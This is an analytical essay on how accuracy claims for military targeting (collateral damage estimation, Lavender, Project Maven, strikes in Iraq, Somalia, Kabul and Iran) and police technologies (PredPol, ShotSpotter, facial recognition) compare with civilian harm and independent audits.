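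The 2015 instruction also states that the analyst who estimates the damage is not mainly responsible for identifying the target. This division of labour is sensible, but it means the estimate assumes that the target has been identified correctly. If the man in the house turns out to be a shopkeeper, a forecast of no civilian deaths was wrong even if the analyst made no mistake in the calculation.

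The Joint Staff was still teaching the collateral damage estimation method in August 2026, and Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon calls it rigorous and updates it regularly. McNeal writes in the abstract of *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* that the method is meant to keep the chance of killing or seriously wounding a non-combatant below 10%. He reports that fewer than 1% of the planned operations that followed it under US Central Command harmed civilians. He attributes 70% of those cases to mistaken identification, 22% to malfunctioning weapons, and 8% to commanders knowingly accepting the harm as proportionate.

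If an air force carried out 10,000 such strikes and 100 harmed civilians, commanders would have expected harm in only eight of those 100. McNeal concludes that civilian casualties are nearly always unintentional. He suggests the record may partly support the CIA's claims of no civilian deaths.

The figure excludes many dangerous attacks, such as air strikes to help troops under fire, for which there is often no time to follow the whole method. It also depends on the military knowing whom it harmed. If staff miss a death when they review a strike, the strike is counted as a success for the method.

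### A ground survey in Iraq

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated that second problem. The American-led coalition against the Islamic State group said that 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157. Khan and Gopal spent 18 months checking that figure and published the result, "The Uncounted", in the New York Times Magazine in November 2017.

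On Khan's first trip, to the northern town of Qayara, five of the ten strikes she examined had harmed civilians. That sample was too small to support much of a conclusion. She told WNYC in *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* that she kept returning until it had grown to 103 strikes, including some that had harmed nobody. About one in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the official rate.

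The journalists tried several distance thresholds for deciding which strikes to include, and the share stayed close to one in five. With a 600-metre threshold, for example, 15 of 65 strikes killed at least 54 people in total, according to the passage reproduced in Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings* (2018).

A sample from a few towns can't establish the rate for a whole country. People there may have lived unusually close to Islamic State positions, and bombs dropped in open desert would have killed fewer civilians. Strikes that harmed no one are also easier to overlook, because people remember them less clearly than the ones that killed a neighbour.

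But these problems are probably too small to make the official figure credible. At the official rate of one deadly strike in 157, a sample of 103 would usually contain one or none, but the journalists found about 20. If the coalition's total of 89 deadly strikes in Iraq were complete, the sample would include more than a fifth of them but fewer than one in a hundred of all its strikes. For the local rate to match the official one, Khan and Gopal would have had to overlook about 3,000 harmless strikes in the places they surveyed.

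One family's case shows how a death could go uncounted. In September 2015 the coalition bombed a home it had mistaken for an Islamic State headquarters, killing four members of the Rezzo family. Officials eventually admitted the mistake, according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), but three weeks after the article appeared the coalition had still not responded publicly to the survey as a whole. A Central Command spokesman had called the coalition's air war "one of the most precise air campaigns in military history" (The Week, *America-led airstrikes are killing a staggering number of Iraqi civilians*).

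### The military's own files

Khan then used freedom of information requests to obtain 1,300 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties, and visited sites of the strikes. The New York Times published her findings in December 2021. Intimacies of Remote Warfare summarises the causes she found as flawed intelligence, misidentified targets and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs.

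The files are better evidence than the survey about what went wrong, because they show what soldiers thought at the time. They are less useful for estimating how often things went wrong, since the military opened an assessment only when somebody reported or noticed possible harm. None of the records Khan received contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. An army could therefore document hundreds of mistakes without holding anyone responsible for them, although the lack of such findings does not prove that nobody was careless.

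### Somalia and Kabul

Until April 2019, US Africa Command maintained that its air strikes in Somalia had killed no civilians. It then admitted that a strike a year earlier had killed a woman and a child. Amnesty International had just reported 14 civilian deaths from five other strikes, and the command's general had ordered a review. Staff had found evidence of the two deaths soon after the strike but had not passed it on to headquarters. Airwars's count of civilians killed by American strikes in Somalia was many times higher than the command's.

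The two deaths were not among the 14 that Amnesty had reported. Because outsiders had missed a case that the military knew about, and the military denied others that outsiders had documented, the true number could be higher than either side's count. Much of the bombing took place in areas controlled by the armed group al-Shabaab, where journalists could rarely go and witnesses took a risk by speaking to foreigners.

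On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white car in a Kabul courtyard. Officials said they had stopped an imminent bombing by the local branch of the Islamic State, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". The missile had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

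New York Times reporters interviewed his relatives and colleagues and obtained security camera footage of his last day. It showed him loading the car with containers of water, which the military had apparently taken for explosives. Nineteen days after the strike, the head of Central Command admitted it was a mistake.

An Air Force inspector general reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the laws of war, although video showed a child present two minutes before the launch. The Pentagon punished nobody but later began a wider reform programme on civilian harm.

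Officials took a year to admit two deaths in Somalia but less than three weeks to admit ten in Kabul. This fits the prediction that a precision claim will backfire when reporters can reach the site and identify the dead. It is only one comparison, though, and worldwide attention on Kabul that week may also explain the faster admission.

### Why the two counts differ

Official reviewers have information that outsiders lack. ODNI lists video, intercepted communications and informants, and notes that terrorist groups spread false reports of civilian deaths, which local media may repeat. A family may call a dead man a civilian because they don't know, or don't want to say, that he belonged to an armed group. Outsiders can also blame the wrong air force, especially where several are bombing the same city.

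An analyst watching from above can't see who is inside a house. The coalition in Iraq counted deaths mostly from video and its own strike records, and seldom considered reports from outside groups. Its staff were judging their own side's decisions, often with the same assumptions that had led to the strike, so if they believed a house was a headquarters, they had little reason to look for civilian deaths there.

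Some disagreements are about definitions. ODNI considers whether a person does work for an armed group like that of a regular soldier, or is otherwise integrated into it. Two people could agree on every fact about a driver who sometimes worked for the Taliban and still disagree about whether he was a civilian.

Outsiders could settle more of these disputes by comparing the two lists strike by strike, but governments have often made that impossible. ODNI published totals without naming countries or strikes. The Cipher Brief notes that in late 2018 the Pentagon stopped publishing the places and times of its strikes in Syria, so outside investigators could no longer easily match a bombed house to an official record.

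### Weapon, identification or forecast

Misidentification, which a more accurate missile would not prevent, is the main cause of civilian deaths in most of the evidence from 2009 onwards. It accounts for 70% of the failures in McNeal's figures and for the strike on the Rezzo family's home, the Kabul strike and probably Datta Khel. Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the US military has admitted inaccurate or incomplete information led to several operations that may have killed civilians.

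Bad forecasts are harder to count. McNeal's three causes add up to 100% and leave no obvious place for an attack in which the target was correct, the weapon worked, and the staff did not know that civilians were nearby. In 2017, for example, a general approved a strike on two snipers in Mosul without knowing that civilians were in the building. McNeal may have classified such cases as failures of identification, but a better procedure for identifying snipers would not have prevented this one.

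The weapon itself caused about a fifth of the failures McNeal describes. Weapons were probably a larger problem in 1991, when most bombs were unguided.

Commanders can reduce harm without changing the weapon. A special operations task force in Afghanistan noticed that civilians were more likely to die when aircraft supporting ground troops struck walled compounds. McNeal reports that incidents fell dramatically after the commander restricted such strikes, and that the NATO-led force later adopted the restriction across the country.

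## AI target selection in Gaza, Somalia, Iraq and Iran

Guided bombs usually land where pilots aim them, and armies now use AI to help choose the aim points. The Israeli army and the American company Palantir both say that using AI makes attacks more accurate. Outsiders find these claims harder to check than claims about the accuracy of bombs. Most of what they know about AI targeting comes from anonymous officers, a few official remarks and people who survived the strikes.

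### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army uses a system called the Gospel to suggest buildings to attack, such as suspected command posts and weapons stores. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said the software produced 100 a day during the 2021 war, and that the army attacked half of them. Some Israeli officers compared the system to a "mass assassination factory", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

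Lavender suggests people instead of buildings. The best-known account of it comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They described roughly this process:

1. Engineers gave the software data about people whom the army already believed to be members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The software learned what those people had in common, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.
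3. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
4. The army chose a score above which a person became a potential target.
5. Once staff had approved a name, another program alerted them when the person entered his home, and aircraft often bombed him there.

At one stage Lavender's list contained 37,000 names. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and concluded that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then authorised officers to use the list widely. Officers told Abraham that after this they often checked little more than whether the target was a man. One of them, quoted by Airwars, said he spent "20 seconds for each target" and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

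If this account is right, an accuracy figure led directly to less checking, as critics of precision claims predict. The account also contrasts with the experiments in which Israeli personnel were reluctant to follow targeting software. But after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 the army was under great pressure to find targets quickly, and it might have relaxed its checks even without the figure.

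The 90% is a positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who were correctly identified as linked to Hamas, whereas lawyers need to know whether a person was a fighter. According to Abraham's sources, the software sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. The figure also does not account for anyone else in the house.

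The Israeli army denies much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the software or approval records, so they can't settle the disagreement. The officers spoke anonymously, but several described the same process, and some described their own part in it.

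### The score that commanders accept

The score that commanders chose as Lavender's cutoff may have mattered more than the 20-second reviews of targets that much of the debate concerns. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of names changed constantly because it depended on where the army set the bar for a Hamas operative.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the army sets a high threshold and gets 10,000 names, of which 95% are correct and 500 are mistakes. It then lowers the threshold to reach 37,000 names, and only 80% of the additional 27,000 are correct. The longer list contains 500 + 5,400 = 5,900 mistakes, an error rate of about 16%. Officers who had tested a sample of the shorter list would still believe that the error rate was 5%.

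If reviewers carefully checked the long list and caught half of the mistakes, 2,950 would remain, almost six times as many as on the short list with no review. Reviewers would have to catch more than nine mistakes in ten to make up for the lower threshold. One person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but reviewing each name for two hours would take 74,000 hours.

More review time helps only if reviewers have new evidence. An analyst who spends two hours rereading the phone records that produced the score may just agree with the software. Listening to the man's calls or asking an informant could reveal that he is a firefighter.

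### Casualty cut-offs in Gaza

Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted strikes on junior militants that could kill 15 or 20 civilians, and sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. They also said the army preferred unguided bombs for the homes of junior militants, to save its more expensive weapons. An army could therefore claim that its software identified people accurately while using bombs that were less accurate than others it owned.

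A New York Times investigation in December 2024 gave a similar figure, reporting that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. A second order limited the number of civilians whom strikes could endanger to 500 a day, but the army lifted that limit two days later. The proportionality rule doesn't require a daily limit, so the second order was stricter than the law in that respect. The army told the newspaper that it had changed its rules after the attack but had continued to follow the law.

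The share of fighters among the dead can be estimated only for the war as a whole. In August 2025 Abraham and the Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by that May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. The listed fighters made up about 17% of that total. The army disputed the reporting. The true share is probably higher, because the army could not have named every fighter it killed. The figure covers every kind of attack, so it doesn't show how many of the people Lavender recommended were militants.

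### Project Maven

Project Maven began in the United States as an effort to label objects in drone video. Google left the project in 2018. Shabibi (2026) describes its two main parts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars. Engineers trained computer vision models on large amounts of drone and satellite imagery to detect vehicles, people and other objects. Palantir's Maven Smart System then put these detections on one screen with data from radar, satellites and written reports, so that officers could choose targets faster.

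Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, said the programme could support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said a 20-person team using both parts of the programme had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

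These figures measure speed, and the published accuracy figures are much less impressive. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) reports that the earliest models had detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Airwars says accuracy can also fall below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

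"Detection accuracy" could mean two things here. The software might find only three in ten of the trucks in a video, in which case the army misses targets. Or only three in ten of the objects it labels as trucks might be trucks, which is more dangerous to civilians because analysts have to catch the other seven before anyone attacks them.

Palantir told Airwars and the Intercept, an American news site, that Maven's superior technology was critical to protecting civilians. It also said the US military could now win wars in a "responsible, precise" way, but its reply included no error rate.

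### A vehicle in Barisha

A strike in October 2019 shows that a correct detection can still end in disaster. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press.

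Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show whether its occupants were fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi or labourers on their way home. The commander had troops nearby and probably little time to find out. Without the software, he might not have faced the decision. Better detection can therefore endanger civilians if an army finds more vehicles without getting better at identifying who is inside them.

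The military rejected Barakat's claim. After an NPR investigation, it opened another review but never released the results. Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so the journalists who first questioned the strike could not have asked how the software was tested or what it had shown the commander.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes.

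One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later acknowledged killing a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars and the Independent identified him and argued that this appeared to be the first time any military had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

Asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Either answer could be honest, but they are hard to reconcile, because an investigator who does not know whether a tool was used can't rule it out as a cause.

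Al-Rawi seems to have been a bystander, so his death may have had little to do with identification. If the car was a proper target, the failure was in the forecast of civilian harm or in the decision to fire while he was beside it. If the software mistook an ordinary car for a military one, nobody should have fired. Determining which happened would require knowing who owned the car and why the military chose it.

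Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's strike reviews and says they assess whether a strike harmed civilians but have not examined the technology used to choose the target. The reviews could therefore be complete by their own standards without showing whether Maven was making strikes safer.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation tried to measure Maven's effect across many strikes. According to Manson, the software arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

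| Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, but that part of the increase is less certain because it rests on few cases. About nine strikes harmed civilians in the earlier period and just over 30 in the later one, so the rise from one in seven strikes to one in five could easily be chance.

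A rise after the software arrived does not show that the software caused it. In March 2017, nine months earlier, President Trump had reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era rules (The Intercept (2019)). Those rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes, more deaths per strike, or both.

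Maven could have contributed too, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. It might instead have prevented worse harm. Shabibi found no evidence that it made targeting more accurate, but he says the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used AI that Maven's role is almost impossible to establish.

The nine months between March and December 2017, which had the looser rules but not Maven, allow a rough test. If strikes and deaths jumped in those months, the rules would be the more likely cause, but if they jumped only after December, the software would be more suspect. The test would still be weak, because commanders may have taken months to use their new freedom.

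Officials published little useful information. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. Manson adds that mistakes there carried lower operational risks. This suggests that the military tested its new software where fewer people were likely to notice errors. However, engineers also had a practical reason to start there, because they had trained the first models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

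In the first half of 2019, Africa Command had internal reports of seven attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but it acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for that year (The Intercept, 2020). Outsiders now have even less information. According to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and by the start of December 2026 it had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia that year.

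### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month with the help of the Maven Smart System. That is about one every 86 seconds on the first day and more than 400 a day over the month. The system supported the campaign as a whole, so these figures do not show that software picked every target.

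Two weeks into the war Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, supporters of fast targeting lose one of their best arguments, that attacking more targets ends a war sooner and so spares civilians.

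### The school in Minab

On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the school week. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media gave a total of 168.

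The Iranian school that was struck stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images analysed by Amnesty International, which show that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. An analyst relying on information about ten years out of date could have taken it for a military building.

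A UN fact-finding mission on Iran interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos and photographs. It concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the base next door explained the damage (The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026)). Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first (YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026)).

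The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. In law, indiscriminate attacks include those that the attacker does not direct at a specific military target, so a missile can hit exactly what its crew aimed at and still be part of an indiscriminate attack. The finding also covered a strike that day on the southern city of Lamerd, where the mission said that a Precision Strike Missile had spread tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, killing 22 people. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

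Investigators have established much less about AI's role. O'Connor reports that the media have attributed the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and ignored warnings. The Pentagon has not published its findings. Maven supported the first day's attacks, but that does not show what it did with this target. The software might have proposed the school as a target, displayed an entry that analysts had made years earlier, or moved that entry up a list so quickly that nobody looked at a recent photograph. An up-to-date database would have prevented the last two mistakes, while the first would point to a fault in the model.

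Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, thinks who made the decision matters less than whether anyone checks the result. In his experience, false assumptions that nobody challenged often led to civilian casualties. He told O'Connor that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing procedures.

Identification accuracy can be high even when an error causes grave civilian harm. If the school had been the only wrong target among the first 1,000, accuracy for that day would still have been 99.9%, because each target counts equally, whether it is an empty warehouse or a school full of children.

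Outsiders examined Minab closely, with video, satellite images and fragments of evidence that investigators rarely had in Somalia, but the official response has been slow. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, but delayed the related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In May, Cooper conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali (2026), *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them in late November, almost nine months after the strike. By contrast, it admitted its mistake in Kabul in 19 days. Public attention therefore does not guarantee a quick admission, even when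 outsiders can show what happened.

### Records that could settle the question

None of these cases proves that people relied on claims of accuracy instead of checking targets, although the account of Lavender comes close. Four kinds of records would show much more clearly whether this happened.

- **The origin of each target.** Investigators need to know whether software proposed a target, ranked it or only displayed it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on intelligence that AI has generated, so the military could copy that notice into the file for each strike.
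- **Scores and cut-offs.** A dated list of the scores that commanders accepted would show whether they lowered the bar when they wanted more targets, and whether anyone tested the software again afterwards.
- **What reviewers did.** The useful details are how long a reviewer spent, what evidence he opened, and how often he rejected a recommendation. If one name in ten is wrong and reviewers reject one in a thousand, they are missing almost all of the mistakes.
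- **Results for each strike.** These should include who died and whether the target was what the file said it was. Investigators would also need them for strikes that nobody complained about.

With these records, investigators could compare how the same officers worked before and after they received an accuracy figure. For Lavender, the relevant date is about two weeks into the war, when staff finished checking their sample. If officers had been spending an hour on each name before that date and 20 seconds after it, the 90% figure would be the likely reason. If they were already approving names in 20 seconds during the first days of bombing, pressure to find targets would be a better explanation.

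## Accuracy figures in predictive policing, gunshot detection and facial recognition

Outsiders can check police technology more easily than targeting software. Victims report burglaries whether or not a computer predicted them, and someone a camera wrongly flags can tell a journalist. Reporters and city auditors have used such evidence to test the accuracy figures that companies and police forces advertise. Some of their results differ from the advertised figures by a factor of ten or more, often because the two sides measured different things.

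### Predicting where crimes will happen

PredPol, an American company that later renamed itself Geolitica, sold software that told police each day where to patrol. It adapted a method from earthquake research. A burglary seems to raise the risk of another one nearby for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The software divides a city into squares about 150 metres wide and scores each one:

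*expected crimes per day = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)*

The software calculates the background rate from the past year's crimes. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. Suppose a square normally has one burglary every 100 days, and θ and ω are both 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds about 0.009 to the background rate of 0.01 a day, so the risk almost doubles. After a month, the addition has shrunk to 0.0005. The software lists the 20 highest-scoring squares for each shift.

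*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared predictive software with police crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol and three more advised it. The software and an analyst each chose 20 squares for every 12-hour shift, and the researchers tested each list by counting crimes on days when officers were not using it. In one Los Angeles division, 4.7% of crimes fell inside the software's squares and 2.1% inside the analyst's. Randomly chosen squares would have contained about 1%. The software's squares also contained more crimes than the analysts' in both Kent divisions, with 9.8% compared to 6.8% in one and 6.8% compared to 4.0% in the other.

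The Markup tested the same software in Plainfield, New Jersey, with much worse results. Its *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), which Suchman cites, found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions from 2018 matched a reported crime. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

These results are compatible because PredPol's founders had measured the share of crimes that fell inside a predicted square, while The Markup's headline figure was the share of predictions that were correct (the positive predictive value). Both figures can be calculated for both places.

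| | Los Angeles division | Plainfield |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crimes that fell inside a predicted square | 4.7% | 10% |
| Share of predictions that matched a crime | About 1% | Under 0.5% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the reporters used larger squares and the police forces were predicting different crimes. But the software was wrong roughly 99 times in 100 even in its founders' trial.

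Even perfect software would have scored badly on the second row. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types, and the company issued about 80 predictions a day. If every crime had fallen inside exactly one predicted square, more than 98% of the predictions would have been wrong. The 10% is also hard to judge. The Markup thought the software did slightly better than darts thrown at a map, but did not compare it with an analyst, which was the comparison PredPol's claim was based on.

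Police buy the software to reduce crime, but the evidence that it does so is weaker than it looks. In the Los Angeles trial, officers received either the software's list or the analyst's each day, chosen at random, and did not know which they had. Mohler and colleagues estimated that average patrols of the software's squares cut crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week, compared with no such patrols. The estimate for the analysts' squares was about half as large and could have been chance. Both estimates are so uncertain that the difference between them could easily be chance too. Officers also visited the squares when they had time to spare, which is less often on days with many crimes, and this could explain part of the link between patrols and lower crime.

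CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that summarises research, describes the 7.4% as a reduction compared with patrols based on analysts' predictions. The trial did not find that, but a city council reading the official summary could easily believe it did.

Patrols can also distort the data the software learns from. Two streets might each have ten drug offences a month, of which residents report two. If officers patrolling the first street notice three more, the records show five offences there and two on the other street. The software then sends officers back to the first street, where they notice more. Burglary and car theft records are less affected because victims usually discover these crimes themselves. In one Los Angeles division, 62% of the software's squares were still on the list 30 days later, so officers would keep returning to the same blocks.

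Feedback could help to explain why the software sent officers disproportionately to poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in an earlier investigation covering 38 places, but crime may also have been higher there, and victims in those groups are more likely to report it. Plainfield can't settle the question, because its police said they never used the predictions to direct patrols. That made it a good place to test accuracy because, as The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains, officers who visit a square might deter the predicted crime and make a good prediction look wrong.

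The most useful figure for judging proportionality would be the number of crimes the software prevents beyond those ordinary patrols prevent. A court would weigh it against the number of people officers stop in the squares without finding anything. A police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience, which suggests a cheaper alternative. A 1% chance of a crime somewhere in a square gives an officer almost no reason to suspect a particular person walking through it.

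### Listening for gunshots

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and its engineers moved to SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire with networks of microphones. When several microphones pick up a loud bang, the system calculates its location from the times and angles at which the sound arrived. Software discards noises that are clearly not gunfire, and a company employee listens to the rest and decides whether to alert the police, ideally within a minute.

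ShotSpotter advertised 97% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and said a data science firm had independently confirmed this. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which ShotSpotter commissioned, shows how the company arrived at such figures. Police tell ShotSpotter when they think it has made a mistake, and ShotSpotter decides whether it did. Every other alert counts as correct. By this method, the system was 97.69% accurate from 2019 to 2021, and only 0.36% of its alerts were false. Both figures are shares of alerts, so the second amounts to a claim that the positive predictive value is above 99%.

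Edgeworth recognized that police departments that rarely reported errors might inflate the accuracy rate. When it removed the departments that reported least, the rate fell by less than one percentage point. That test would reveal a few unusually careless departments, but not a general habit of ignoring false alerts. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) objected that the calculation omits errors that police don't report, and that customer reports cannot replace tests under realistic conditions.

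Shots that the system misses are just as easy to overlook. Edgeworth's introduction cites an estimate that 88% of gunfire goes unreported, so police would seldom know that ShotSpotter had missed a shot. Early studies, in 1998 and 2002, measured detection more directly and found that the technology detected 72% and 81% of gunshots, according to *Police Technology* from ICJIA, Illinois's criminal justice research agency.

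The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 gunshot alerts over 17 months. Police recorded evidence of a gun offence after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The share rises to 10.9% if the alerts with no recorded outcome, about a sixth of the total, are excluded.

In 2024, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of gunshot detection alerts as shootings in the months it sampled. For June 2023, it separated alerts that police judged false from those they could not resolve.

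| What police concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

The figure in the last row is about 14 times the false alert rate in the company's audit, although it covers only one city in one month.

Some of the 771 alerts in the middle row may have been real gunfire. A revolver keeps its spent casings, a gunman may drive away before officers arrive, and a bullet in a wall may go unnoticed. New York's police said that later evidence might confirm more of the shootings, but they did not track this. Evidence can also make a false alert look real. Chicago's count included all homicides, a few of which may not have involved guns, and finding an illegal gun near the site of an alert does not show that anyone fired it. In New York that June, the share of alerts caused by real gunfire could have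 been anywhere from about 13% to 95%, and neither 97% nor 9% is a good estimate of it.

New York's contract made matters worse by leaving false alerts out of the performance score:

*alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings the system missed + shootings it wrongly dismissed)*

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and dismissed five others, which gave it a score of 78% against a target of 90%. If it had also sent 200 alerts about firecrackers, its score would have risen to 91%, above the target.

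Smart Cities Dive reports that ShotSpotter thought the auditors had used the wrong metrics. The police argued that the alerts mattered mainly because they brought officers to shootings faster, which could save a wounded person's life. The comptroller found that officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after an emergency call, while the publicly claimed advantage was five minutes.

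To judge whether a gunshot detection system's benefits outweigh its harms, a court or council would need to know what share of the alerts are real gunshots, how many victims officers reach in time because of them, and how many innocent people officers stop. Chicago police documented stops of 1,740 people after 1,056 of the alerts, and recovered a gun in 152 of those incidents. Even a correct alert establishes only that somebody fired and can't identify who did.

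The inspector general also found that some officers treated people differently in areas with frequent alerts. In some reports of stops, officers cited the number of alerts in the neighbourhood instead of a particular alert. An unconfirmed alert could therefore contribute to suspicion of someone who walked past weeks later.

### Matching faces

British figures for live facial recognition are much better. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about ten false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the cameras with 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, about 99% or more of the alerts were correct, compared with 51% in the hypothetical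 deployment of 100,000 faces.

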